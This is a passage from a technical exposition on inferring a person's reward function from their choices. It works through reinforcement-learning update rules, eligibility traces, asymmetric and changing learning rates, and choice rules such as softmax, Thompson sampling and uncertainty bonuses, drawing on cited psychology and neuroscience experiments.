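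Psychologists usually see the outcomes and set the payoffs too, but they still have to assume how much participants value those payoffs. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* (van Maanen and Miletić, 2020) points out that the usual model treats 100 points as worth exactly 100 to every participant. The points could be worth twice as much to one person as to another, or the second hundred could be worth less than the first. So a researcher who sets the payoffs still doesn't know the participant's own reward function, which is the one that matters to an observer.

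### The scale of the rewards

Even with unlimited data, an observer that knows the learner uses the delta rule and softmax cannot find out some things, including the size of the rewards.

Multiply every reward by a positive number c. The learner starts with all values at 0, and 0 multiplied by c is still 0. If at some point all her values are c times what they would have been, then after the next reward

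cQ + α(cr − cQ) = c[Q + α(r − Q)]

which is again c times the original value. So all her values are c times larger throughout. If her inverse temperature is also β/c instead of β, then the product that enters the softmax is (β/c) × cQ = βQ, and every choice has the same probability as before. No record can distinguish a learner who gets 1 from an apple and has β = 2 from one who gets 10 and has β = 0.2. The learning rate plays no part in this exchange. Van Maanen and Miletić give the same derivation and note that α remains identifiable.

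Researchers therefore fix one of the two numbers. Most set the reward for a win to 1 and estimate β. *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility* fixes β at 1 in all but one of its models and estimates a "reinforcement sensitivity", which multiplies the values as β does. The model fits equally well either way.

This matters when someone compares people. Let γ be the number that converts points into worth for a particular person. Van Maanen and Miletić warn that a trait that correlates with β in a study that fixed γ at 1 may actually correlate with γ. They say such a study estimates the ratio β/γ, but their update rule implies that it estimates the product βγ, because a person who feels every reward twice as strongly behaves like one whose β is twice as high. Similarly, an observer may find that one listener chooses jazz more consistently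 than another, but it can't tell whether the first listener enjoys jazz more or just makes fewer random choices.

The missing scale matters less for a single person. The observer can still learn that jazz is worth three times as much to her as folk, as long as it knows which value counts as zero.

### Where zero lies

Softmax depends only on differences in value, so a constant added to every reward can't be inferred from a stationary demonstrator's choices in a bandit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues settle the constant by convention, requiring the rewards of all actions to add up to a fixed total. Suppose someone with β = 2 plays jazz 70% of the time and folk 30%. The difference in reward is then log(0.7/0.3)/2, or about 0.42. With a total of 1, the rewards are 0.71 for jazz and 0.29 for folk, while with a total of 0 they are 0.21 and −0.21.

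A delta-rule learner does reveal something about this constant, because she updates only the options she has tried. If every reward rises by k, the value of an option she has tried n times rises by

k × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

With α = 0.5 and k = 1, her value for an option rises by 0.5 if she has tried it once, by 0.75 if she has tried it twice, and not at all if she has never tried it. This changes the differences between her values, and so changes her choices.

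The four button presses show the effect. In each of the following candidates, an apple is worth exactly 1 more than a banana:

| Worth of an apple | Worth of a banana | Likelihood of A, B, B, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.087 |

The first candidate makes the record more than twice as probable as the third. The learner got a banana from A and then tried B for the first time. We would expect this if she disliked the banana, because if she had enjoyed it, A would have looked better to her than an untried button. A learner's record can therefore help distinguish a person who likes apples from one who merely dislikes bananas, which a stationary demonstrator's choices in a bandit can never do.

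The observer measures this dislike relative to what the learner expected at the start. Suppose the apple is worth 1 and the banana 0, but she began by expecting 1 from each button. Her first banana is then a disappointment of 1, and all her choice probabilities are the same as in the first row of the table. In general, adding the same constant to every reward and to every starting value changes nothing. If all options have the same starting value Q₀, the scale and the zero point can go into a single formula. Writing x for β(Q − Q₀), the learner's update becomes

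x ← x + α[β(r − Q₀) − x]

with every x starting at 0, and she chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(x). The symbols β, r and Q₀ appear only in the combination β(r − Q₀). A long enough record can determine α and this combination for each outcome, but it can't separate the three.

The usual starting value of 0 therefore assumes something about what the person expected, and that assumption may be wrong. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* describes an experiment in which some pairs of options gave 1 or 0 and others gave 0 or −1. When participants faced both kinds of pair, starting values of 0.5 for the first kind and −0.5 for the second predicted their choices better than 0 did. A model that estimated the starting value from the data also fitted well, but not well enough to justify the extra parameter. In this experiment at least,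 people seem to have started with expectations near the middle of the possible outcomes. An observer who assumes 0 for such a person would underrate good outcomes and overrate bad ones, since a win of 1 exceeds her expectation by only 0.5.

Guo and colleagues write that the behaviour of "any natural demonstrator" is unaffected when all rewards rise by the same amount. This holds for the learners in their study, who try every arm before comparing any and then use each arm's average reward, so the added amount cancels. It doesn't hold for a delta-rule learner whose estimates start at 0 and who may leave an option untried for a long time, so whether the zero point can be inferred from behaviour depends on the learning rule.

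### Learning rate and inverse temperature

In principle, a long record determines α separately from β. In a short one they are hard to tell apart. If a delta-rule learner starts at 0 and receives rewards r₁ to rₙ from an option, repeated substitution gives

βQ = αβ[rₙ + (1 − α)rₙ₋₁ + (1 − α)²rₙ₋₂ + … + (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹r₁]

Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) derive this sum in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* for a closely related model in which the values of unchosen options also fade. The latest reward affects the next choice only through the product αβ. The learning rate separately affects only how quickly older rewards lose their weight, so it has no separate effect after a single experience.

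The following table gives the probability that a learner chooses a button that has given a reward of 1 every time over a button whose estimated value is still 0. In all three rows, αβ = 1.

| α | β | After one reward | After two rewards | After very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.87 | above 0.99 |

After one reward, the three learners behave identically. After two, the choice probabilities of the first and last learners differ by five percentage points. Detecting this difference with any confidence would take roughly 200 choices at this stage, which a person passes through only once. The learners become easy to distinguish later, when their values have settled and the choice probabilities depend only on β.

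This ambiguity is sometimes harmless. For the four button presses, the three settings give odds of 15, 16 and 16 to 1 that the learner likes apples, so the observer needed to know only the product αβ. The earlier calculation with α = 0.05 gave much weaker odds because it left β at 2, which reduced αβ to 0.1.

The ambiguity matters more when the person has tried one option far more often than another. Suppose a listener whose estimates started at 0 has played a hundred folk records and one jazz record, and is now equally likely to choose either genre. Her estimate for folk has had time to reach what a folk record is worth to her, but her estimate for jazz is only α times what the jazz record was worth to her. If α = 0.5, she enjoyed the jazz record twice as much as a folk record. If α = 0.1, she enjoyed it ten times as much. An observer who wants to recommend the next record needs to know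 which is right, but her choices so far may provide little evidence.

Variable outcomes help in estimating α because they show how quickly a new reward displaces the old ones. When a bad record follows a run of good ones, a listener with a high α changes her mind at once, while one with a low α hardly reacts. This evidence is missing if the same action always brings the same reward. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* reports this problem in a task with deterministic feedback, where the learning rate and the softmax parameter were so strongly anti-correlated that the researchers couldn't estimate both. They fixed α at 0.06 for every participant, and ran the analysis with six values from 0.01 to 0.20 to check whether their conclusions depended on the choice. With α fixed, they could recover all the other parameters almost perfectly from simulated data.

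Researchers can estimate both parameters from longer records with random payoffs. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 delta-rule learners, each making 1,000 choices between a slot machine that paid 20% of the time and one that paid 80% of the time. The fitted values of α and β agreed fairly well with the true ones, and agreed best when β was between 1 and 10. Below that range, choices are close to random, and above it they are so consistent that increasing β further hardly changes them. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* reports good parameter recovery from a single block of a task unless β was very low.

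Both of these tests gave the fitting procedure the learner's rewards. An observer has to infer the rewards from the same choices, which leaves less evidence for estimating α and β. Giles and Chan suspect that a wrong β does less harm when the observer models a learner than when it models a stationary demonstrator. They base this on how strongly the results for each kind of demonstrator varied with β, but the observer had the correct β in all their experiments. If the learning rule is also unknown, the observer may mistake a difference in how the person learns for a difference in what she wants.

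## Choosing how values are updated

Rescorla and Wagner's delta rule treats every choice as a separate event with its own reward. That works for a listener choosing between genres, but many actions pay off only after further actions. Opening a menu on a music service is worth nothing in itself, although it may be the first step towards a good record. As Diederen and Fletcher explain in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (2020), temporal-difference learning deals with such delays by having the learner predict the whole return instead of only the next reward. The prediction error becomes

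δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the learner's estimate of the return from state s, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The learner then adds αδ to V(s). A step that brings no reward can still produce a positive error if it leads somewhere better than she expected.

To choose, the learner needs a value for each action, and two common rules supply it. They differ in what they take the next state to be worth. Q-learning uses the best action available there:

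δ = r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

SARSA, whose name lists the state, action, reward, next state and next action that it needs, uses the action a′ that the person goes on to take:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The two rules give different results when people make mistakes. Suppose the first step, currently valued at 0.25, leads to a room with a good door valued at 0.75 and a bad one valued at 0, and the person takes the bad door by mistake. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, Q-learning raises the value of the first step to 0.5, while SARSA lowers it to 0.125. The simulated "Q-learner" of Giles and Chan falls in between because it averages the doors' values, weighted by how likely it is to take each door. With β = 2, its new value would be 0.43.

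Researchers have fit both rules to human behavior. *A comparison of reinforcement learning models of human spatial navigation* uses the SARSA error. In *Effort and Substance Use*, Spry, James and colleagues (2026) fit Q-learning to the choices of 100 people between an easy and a hard button-pressing task. The screen showed the money and the odds before every choice, yet Q-learning predicted the choices better than two models that worked out each option's value from that display. Neither of those models could learn, so the result is stronger evidence for learning in general than for Q-learning in particular.

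Q-learning also tends to overestimate the value of having a choice. If a person's estimates of two equally good options are noisy, the higher estimate will on average be too high, so a step that leads to a choice will look better than one that leads to the same reward without a choice. In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023) tested whether 58 people preferred to pick one of two images themselves or have the computer assign one. They chose to pick for themselves 64% of the time. But the preference was just as strong when one image always gave a reward and the other never did, where noise should cause little overestimation. People seem to value choosing for reasons other than this bias.

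### How far back a reward reaches

A corridor with two steps shows how slowly these rules can pass a reward backwards. The learner walks from the start to the middle, then to the end, where she receives a reward of 1. All values begin at 0, α = 0.5 and there is no discounting.

On the first trip, the first step produces no error, because the middle still has a value of 0. The second step produces an error of 1 and raises the middle to 0.5. The start gains value only on the second trip, when it rises to 0.25, halfway from 0 to the middle's 0.5. This rule is called TD(0). A TD(1) learner instead compares each state's value with all the reward that followed it, so the start gains as much as the middle from the first trip onwards.

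| Trips completed | Start, TD(0) | Middle, TD(0) | Start, TD(1) | Middle, TD(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Eligibility traces cover the range between the two. The learner keeps a trace e for every state and action, which is 1 for the one she has just taken and shrinks by a factor γλ at each later step. Every prediction error then updates all the recent actions in proportion to their traces:

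Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α δ e(s, a)

With λ = 0, the learner updates only the value of the latest action, and with λ = 1, the trace fades only through discounting. In the corridor, the learner values the start at 0.25 + 0.5λ after two trips.

An observer who assumes the wrong λ can misidentify what a person finds rewarding. Suppose a gallery has two corridors. The left one passes a painting and ends at a coffee stand, and the right one is empty. A visitor likes only the coffee, which is worth 1 to her, and she learns by TD(1) with β = 2. After one walk down the left corridor, she goes left again with probability 0.73. An observer trying to infer whether she likes the painting or the coffee assumes that she learns by TD(0). Under that assumption, a coffee lover would still choose at random on her second visit, while a painting lover would go left with probability 0.73, because the painting comes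 right after her choice. If the visitor goes left on each of her next three visits, the observer's odds are 2.2 to 1 that she likes the painting.

An observer with the correct λ would stay at 1 to 1, since a TD(1) learner responds only to the total reward and the observer can't tell from the record where that reward came from. Watching more visitors like her would make the TD(0) observer more confident in its mistake, because they behave exactly as it expects painting lovers to. A wrong λ did less harm on Giles and Chan's grid, presumably because the learner picked a direction on every square, and her choices near a reward revealed its position. The gallery visitor, by contrast, has no choice to make once she is in the corridor.

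### What people do after one reward

*One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (Lehmann, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examines how far back in a sequence of choices a single reward affects people's learning. Participants moved through a small maze of six states and a goal by pressing one of two buttons in each state. The states were pictures for 12 participants, sounds for 15, and positions on a screen for 22. In the first round, any three button presses led to the goal, and the program then fixed those presses as the correct ones. In the second round, half of the participants soon returned to the state two steps from the goal.

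TD(0) predicts that participants would choose at random there, because the start of the corridor still has a value of 0 after one trip. But they repeated the successful action 85% of the time. In a control experiment, ten people who received no reward between the two visits repeated their earlier action only 56% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. So a single experience of the reward was enough to reinforce an action taken two steps earlier.

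The best-fitting λ was 0.81 for pictures, 0.96 for sounds and 0.69 for positions. These are group estimates, because no participant made enough choices for an individual one. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* uses reaction times instead and finds similar values, 0.64 to 0.79, for people learning which events tend to follow which. It also rules out both 0 and 1. An observer who has to fix λ in advance would therefore do better with about 0.8 than with 0, the value used in ordinary Q-learning and SARSA.

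Lehmann and colleagues estimate that the trace lasts about ten seconds, but the pace of their task hardly varied, so they couldn't tell whether it fades with time or with each decision. Tartaglia, Clarke and Herzog (2017), in *What to Choose Next?*, found that it fades with the number of decisions. This helps an observer who knows the order of a person's clicks but not their timing. But other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. For example, a person who replays the whole route in her mind after reaching the goal would also learn about its early steps at once, and Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't separate replay from a trace.

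### Evidence for prediction errors

All these rules assume that people learn from prediction errors. Early evidence came from an effect called blocking. An animal first learns that cue A predicts food. The experimenter then presents A together with a new cue B, again followed by food, and the animal learns little or nothing about B. Because A already predicted the food, there was no error to learn from. Rescorla and Wagner's full rule produces this result by subtracting the combined prediction of all the cues present from the reward received. If people learn about music in the same way, a listener who already loves a singer will learn little about the guest on a duet, and an observer should not infer dislike if she later ignores the guest.

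Brain recordings fit the same idea. Diederen and Fletcher describe experiments from 1997 in which Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in macaques. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a picture reliably preceded the juice, they fired at the picture instead, and if the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped, which matches the pattern of a temporal-difference error. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports a closer match in a multi-step task, where the neurons' responses followed the difference between the sum of future rewards and the monkey's prediction of it. In people, L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, increased the error signal in brain scans compared with a drug that blocks dopamine, and participants who took L-DOPA also won more money.

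The main dispute is over whether dopamine carries this error. A rival account, ANCCR, proposes that animals look back from a reward to find what might have caused it, instead of predicting forward from a cue. Its supporters report in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* that the dopamine response to a cue appeared after about 25 trials without reward, but the dip for a missing reward appeared only after about 107. In the standard temporal-difference model, the two develop together or the dip comes first. They concede that a version of this model in which animals learn the timing of the reward later could explain the gap. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* adds that the gradual rise of dopamine before a reward depends on the time between trials, and that temporal-difference models can reproduce this only by changing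 the discount factor without a clear reason.

Other recent evidence favors forward prediction. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, mice chose between two options whose payoffs switched without warning. Prediction errors computed from the animals' probable beliefs about which option was currently good matched the dopamine measurements better than errors from simpler models. Qian and colleagues also defended forward prediction, because they found that unannounced rewards weaken a learned association more than rewards announced by a cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated all the cues as one, in which case any cue before a reward would protect the association.

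An observer has no dopamine measurements and needs only a rule that predicts choices, so most of this can stay unresolved. But if the interval between rewards controls how fast people learn, as the title of the ANCCR paper claims for its animals, then someone who plays one jazz record a week may learn more from each record than someone who plays ten in an evening, and a single learning rate α would not describe both.

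### Learning more from good news

The delta rule gives good and bad surprises equal weight, but in several experiments people weighted them differently. *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning* (Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 50 people chose between pairs of symbols. Each symbol paid €0.50 with a probability of either 25% or 75%, and otherwise nothing. A version of the delta rule with two learning rates, α₊ for positive prediction errors and α₋ for negative ones, fitted better than the standard rule, with average values of α₊ = 0.36 and α₋ = 0.22. In a second experiment, with 35 people, the bad outcome was a loss of €0.50, and the averages were 0.45 and 0.18.

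These averages combine two groups. A single learning rate better described 25 of the first 50 people. For the other 25, α₊ was 0.27 and α₋ only 0.04, so they almost ignored disappointments. They were also more likely to settle on a favourite when both symbols paid equally often (25% of the time).

The consequences for the observer follow from a short calculation. Suppose an option gives a reward of 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the learner's current estimate is V. A win moves the estimate up by α₊(1 − V) and a miss moves it down by α₋V. On average the estimate stops moving when

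p α₊(1 − V) = (1 − p) α₋V

and solving for V gives

V = α₊p / (α₊p + α₋(1 − p))

If the two rates are equal, V = p, the true average. With α₊ = 0.3, α₋ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, V is 0.75. Because the rates don't shrink, her estimate keeps fluctuating around 0.75, and it won't settle at 0.5 however much experience she gets.

Suppose a listener with these learning rates finds half of all jazz records worth 1 and the rest worth nothing, while every folk record is worth 0.6. Her estimate for jazz settles around 0.75. Her estimate for folk settles at 0.6, because once she has learned a constant reward, there are no more errors to weight unequally. She will come to prefer jazz, although folk gives her more on average (0.6 against 0.5). An observer that assumes a single learning rate will mistake 0.75 for the true average worth of jazz. If it is also told which jazz records were good, it will infer that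 each of those is worth 1.5 to her, because half of 1.5 is 0.75. Either way, it will recommend jazz, which leaves her worse off than folk would.

The fitted rates from the first experiment imply errors of a similar size. The table shows where the estimates would settle after enough trials:

| Learner | Option that pays 25% | Option that pays 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal learning rates | 0.25 | 0.75 |
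| α₊ = 0.36, α₋ = 0.22 (average of all 50) | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| α₊ = 0.27, α₋ = 0.04 (average of the 25) | 0.69 | 0.95 |

For the most optimistic group, the value of the poor option rises far more than that of the good one, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.26. An observer that knew β but assumed equal rates would infer these people barely cared which option they got.

Asymmetric learning rates also look like a risk preference. The listener above prefers an uncertain reward to a larger certain one, and with the two rates swapped she would value jazz at 0.25 and avoid it. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* cites a 2012 experiment by Niv and colleagues in which people with a larger α₋ became risk-averse as they learned, and people with a larger α₊ became risk-seeking. What someone would want if she were better informed depends on whether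 she enjoys the gamble or has learned too little from her losses.

Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, asked whether people favour good news in general or only news that supports their choice. Twenty participants saw only the result of the option they chose, and another 20 also saw what the other option would have paid. The first group learned more from positive prediction errors, as before. The second group did the same for the option they chose, but learned more from negative prediction errors for the other option. The model that best described the second group had one learning rate for outcomes that confirmed the choice and another for outcomes that contradicted it. A tendency to repeat one's own choices can produce a similar pattern. In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement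 learning*, the asymmetry disappeared from the first group's data once the model included this tendency.

The review *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* reports that the asymmetry recurs across many tasks and species. Its size varies a great deal. *Prediction-error-dependent processing of immediate and delayed positive feedback* reports a median learning rate of 0.1 for positive feedback and practically 0 for negative. But *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* found higher rates for negative errors in people who were only predicting rewards. This may be because they had made no choice that good news could confirm. An observer shouldn't fix the ratio of α₊ to α₋ in advance, and should allow for people whose rates are equal.

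### Learning rates that change

The learning rate may also change with experience. In the Pearce–Hall model, as Diederen and Fletcher describe it, a surprise makes the learner pay more attention to what comes next:

αₜ = η|δₜ₋₁| + (1 − η)αₜ₋₁

Here |δₜ₋₁| is the size of the last prediction error, good or bad, and η sets how quickly α reacts to it. Suppose a listener's α has fallen to 0.1 because jazz keeps meeting her expectations. If η = 0.5 and a record produces a prediction error of size 1, her α rises to 0.55, so she learns over five times as much from the following record. Under this rule, a change in β can no longer cancel a change in the size of the rewards, because larger rewards produce larger errors, which speed up learning. The observer must therefore decide what size of error counts as 1 before using the rule.

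Statistical theory gives a different reason for α to vary. As *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* explains, a learner who reasons well should change her mind more when she is less certain. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements, makes this exact. If u is the variance of the learner's belief about an option and n is the variance of the noise in its rewards, her learning rate is

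k = u / (u + n)

After each reward, u shrinks to (1 − k)u and then grows by d, the variance of the drift she expects in the option's true worth before the next try. With u = n = 1 and no drift, her learning rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Giles and Chan gave their simulated learners the same kind of schedule, 1/(N + 1) after N visits. If d is 0.5 instead, the rate stays at 1/2, so a Kalman learner who expects that much drift follows the delta rule with α = 0.5.

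The choice between a fixed and a falling learning rate affects how the observer interprets the latest experience. Suppose the listener hears three good jazz records, worth 1 each, and then a dud worth 0. With the falling rate, her estimate is 0.6, as it would be if the dud had come first. With a fixed α of 0.5, it is 0.44. If her rate is falling but the observer assumes it is fixed, her continued interest in jazz will look too strong for someone who has just heard a dud. To explain that interest, the observer has to infer that a good record is worth 1.37 to her.

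People adapt their learning rates to how changeable the world is. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), Behrens and colleagues had participants choose between blue and green. For 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. For another 170 trials, the better colour was correct 80% of the time but switched every 30 or 40 trials. Participants tracked this volatility and gave recent outcomes the appropriate weight. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, the mean fitted α of 20 people rose from 0.39 with no volatility to 0.55 with a little and 0.75 with a lot.

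Volatility can also change how much people learn from good news relative to bad. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards and punishments*, wins and losses varied independently. Participants had a higher learning rate for wins when wins were volatile, and for losses when losses were volatile, while β stayed the same. An α or a ratio of α₊ to α₋ measured in one setting therefore may not hold in another. For example, listeners to a music service that changes its catalogue every week may learn faster than a laboratory task with fixed odds would suggest.

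### Forgetting what was not chosen

In the delta rule, an option that the person leaves alone keeps its value indefinitely. A simple model of forgetting lets the value of every unchosen option b fade at a rate φ:

Q(b) ← (1 − φ)Q(b)

Forgetting of this kind, which Zhu and colleagues include in their model, can make liked and disliked options look more alike than they are. Suppose a listener values jazz at 0.9, then spends ten evenings with folk at a friend's request. With φ = 0.1, her estimate for jazz falls to 0.31. An observer whose model leaves out forgetting will expect her to go back to jazz at once, and if she doesn't, it will lower its estimate of how much she likes jazz. If she had disliked jazz, its value would have risen back towards 0 over the same ten evenings, and the observer would take a second try as evidence that the first record hadn't been so bad.

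The modeller also has to choose what value forgotten options decay towards. Zero is the usual choice, but as with starting values, it may be a poor guess at what a person expects from something she no longer remembers. If she expects 0.5 from an unknown record, forgetting should pull values towards 0.5. A record she valued at 0.3 would then become more attractive the longer she avoided it.

### Learning a policy directly

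A person might also learn what to do without ever estimating what it is worth. She keeps a preference H for each action and chooses by softmax over the preferences. In the simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, she waits until the end of an episode and adds up its reward, G. For each choice she made, she then changes the preferences by

H(a) ← H(a) + αG[1 − π(a)] for the action she took

H(b) ← H(b) − αGπ(b) for every other action

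where π is the probability with which she was choosing each action. These steps follow the gradient of her expected reward, so on average they move the policy in the direction that improves it fastest. Some inference methods rely on learners taking such steps. The reward enters only through the product αG, which means that the observer can't tell a large reward from a high learning rate.

A policy-gradient learner's preferences don't settle at what each action is worth. If jazz is worth 1 and folk 0.5, a delta-rule learner with β = 2 ends up choosing jazz 73% of the time, whereas a policy-gradient learner keeps strengthening her preference for jazz and tends towards choosing it every time. If an observer sees her choose jazz on 99% of evenings and assumes she is a delta-rule learner with β = 2, the observer will infer that jazz is worth 2.3 more than folk instead of 0.5 more.

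An actor–critic learner combines the two approaches. The critic estimates V(s) by temporal-difference learning, and the actor raises or lowers its preference for the latest action in proportion to the critic's prediction error. The learner can end up with a lasting preference between equally good options. Suppose jazz and folk are both worth 1, the critic's estimate and the actor's preferences start at 0, and both parts have a learning rate of 0.5. If the listener happens to play only jazz at first, her preference for jazz and the critic's estimate both climb towards 1. When she finally tries folk, its reward matches the estimate, so there is no prediction error and her preference for folk stays at 0. With β = 2, she will keep choosing jazz 88% of the time. An observer that assumes she chooses by comparing values would conclude that she likes jazz better.

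There is some evidence that people learn in this way. Lehmann and colleagues fitted eight models to their maze data, and REINFORCE described people about as well as Q-learning with traces did. REINFORCE fitted best for sounds and Q-learning with traces fitted best for positions, but over all three groups the differences were not significant. The maze was a weak test because the models' predictions differ most after long experience with rewards of different sizes, whereas every reward in the maze was the same and participants had only seven rounds before the layout changed. Anatomy provides a further hint, since Diederen and Fletcher describe one dopamine pathway that mainly carries prediction errors and another that is thought to help select actions. This resembles the division between critic and actor, but it doesn't show that people store no action values.

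### Matching the rule to the record

For single choices with immediate outcomes, γ and λ have no effect, and the delta rule with one learning rate is a reasonable first model. If the outcomes vary, the next thing to add is usually a second learning rate. Unequal rates change the values the learner settles on, so an observer that assumes a single rate becomes more certain of the wrong answer as the record gets longer. If an action always brings the same reward, its value settles at that reward even when the rates differ, so the second rate matters much less.

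Errors in λ matter mostly for the early part of a record. Lehmann and colleagues note that after many trials the values depend on γ but not on λ. An observer should therefore include traces when modeling someone's first few attempts at a task with delayed rewards, but can usually leave them out for a long record of a familiar route. A falling learning rate also matters most in the first few experiences, as long as the rewards are stable. If they change over time, the observer needs a rule whose learning rate can rise again, such as Pearce–Hall or a Kalman filter with drift. Forgetting is worth including when the record has long gaps between tries of the same option. The case for a policy learner is strongest when choices become almost certain although the outcomes seem to differ little, but a delta-rule learner with a high β would behave in much the same way.

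An observer that doesn't know which rule a person uses can average over the rules, as it would over an unknown α. In the gallery, the observer that assumed TD(0) gave odds of 2.2 to 1 for the painting. If it had considered TD(0) and TD(1) equally likely, it would have given odds of 1.4 to 1 after the same three visits.

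## Choosing how values become choices

Every update rule produces an estimate of each option's value, and the observer needs a choice rule to predict what the learner will choose given those estimates. Softmax treats every choice of a lower-valued option as noise. But people also pick such options because their finger slipped, because they hardly know the option and are curious, or because they picked it last time. An observer that leaves out these reasons will change the inferred reward to explain the choices.

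### Alternatives to plain softmax

Suppose a listener has heard one jazz record and then nine folk records. Her estimates are now 0.4 for jazz and 0.6 for folk. How likely she is to play jazz next depends on her choice rule.

The smallest change to softmax is to add a lapse rate ε, the share of choices that she makes at random among the K options:

P(a) = (1 − ε) × softmax(a) + ε/K

Adding a lapse rate, a small probability that the person chooses at random, stops the observer from reading too much into a single mistake. If jazz is worth 1 more than folk to someone who knows both, and β = 10, the softmax probability of choosing folk is about 1 in 22,000. One mis-click would then be strong evidence against the correct reward function. A lapse rate of 5% raises the probability to 1 in 40.

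An ε-greedy learner picks her top-rated option except in a fraction ε of trials, when she chooses at random, so she is just as consistent when her estimates are 0.51 and 0.50 as when they are 0.9 and 0.1. Her choices show which option she currently ranks first, but not how much higher she rates it than the others.

A Thompson-sampling learner picks the option with the highest random draw from her beliefs. With two options and normally distributed beliefs, this gives

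P(jazz) = Φ([Q(jazz) − Q(folk)] / √(σ²(jazz) + σ²(folk)))

where σ is the standard deviation of her belief about a genre and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Uncertainty brings her choices closer to 50–50, but she still favours the genre with the higher estimate. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* points out that this holds only for two options. Suppose she estimates folk, jazz and blues at 0.5 each and is unsure only about blues. Her draw for blues beats 0.5 half the time, so she plays blues on half of her evenings and each of the others on a quarter.

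A learner with an uncertainty bonus deliberately favours options she knows less well. One version is

P(a) ∝ exp(β[Q(a) + b/√n(a)])

where n(a) is the number of times she has tried option a and b sets the size of the bonus.

Finally, a choice kernel makes her repeat herself whatever the outcome. She keeps a trace C for each option, which moves towards 1 when she chooses the option and towards 0 when she doesn't:

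C(a) ← C(a) + τ(1 − C(a)) for the chosen option

C(b) ← (1 − τ)C(b) for every other option

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a) + φC(a))

The weight φ sets how strongly she tends to repeat her past choices, and a negative φ makes her tend to alternate. If τ = 1, only her last choice affects this tendency.

The table below gives the probability that the listener plays jazz under each rule, with β = 5 where the rule uses it. The last column gives the difference in value, jazz minus folk, that an observer assuming plain softmax would infer from that probability. The true difference between her estimates is −0.2 in every row.

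| Choice rule | Probability of jazz | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.27 | −0.20 |
| Softmax with lapses (ε = 0.1) | 0.29 | −0.18 |
| ε-greedy (ε = 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.59 |
| Thompson sampling (σ = 0.6/√n) | 0.38 | −0.10 |
| Uncertainty bonus (b = 0.6) | 0.73 | +0.20 |
| Choice kernel (φ = 1, τ = 0.5) | 0.12 | −0.40 |

Most of these errors change how strong her preference for folk appears to be. Leaving out the bonus reverses it.

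### Mistaking curiosity for liking

With the bonus, folk scores 0.6 + 0.6/√9 = 0.8 and jazz scores 0.4 + 0.6/√1 = 1.0. Multiplying the gap of 0.2 by β gives 1, so the listener chooses jazz with probability 0.73. An observer that watches many listeners in this position but ignores the bonus will conclude from their choices that jazz is worth 0.2 more to them than folk, although their experience so far favours folk by 0.2.

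The order of one listener's choices can correct this. Suppose that every record of a genre is worth the same to her, and that the observer considers two candidates equally likely: folk is worth 0.6 and jazz 0.4, or the reverse. When she plays a second jazz record, an observer whose model omits the bonus gives odds of 2.7 to 1 that she prefers jazz. An observer whose model includes it gives only 1.3 to 1, because she would probably have tried jazz again under either candidate. If she then returns to folk, the first observer is back at 1 to 1, but the second gives odds of 3.4 to 1 that she prefers folk. Leaving jazz while it still had a bonus of 0.42 suggests that she didn't like what she heard.

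Assuming a bonus that doesn't exist is equally harmful. If a plain softmax learner values jazz 0.2 more than folk, she also chooses jazz with probability 0.73, and an observer that assumes she has this bonus will infer that she prefers folk.

### Do people explore on purpose?

In most bandit tasks, people choose good options more often and so know them better, which makes curiosity hard to separate from value. In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) solved this by controlling what people knew before their first free choice. In their horizon task, 31 students each played 320 games with two slot machines. The machines' average payoffs differed by 4 to 30 points, and each machine's payoffs had a standard deviation of 8. The experimenters dictated the first four plays, so that participants had seen each machine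 twice, or one machine once and the other three times. Participants then had either one free choice or six.

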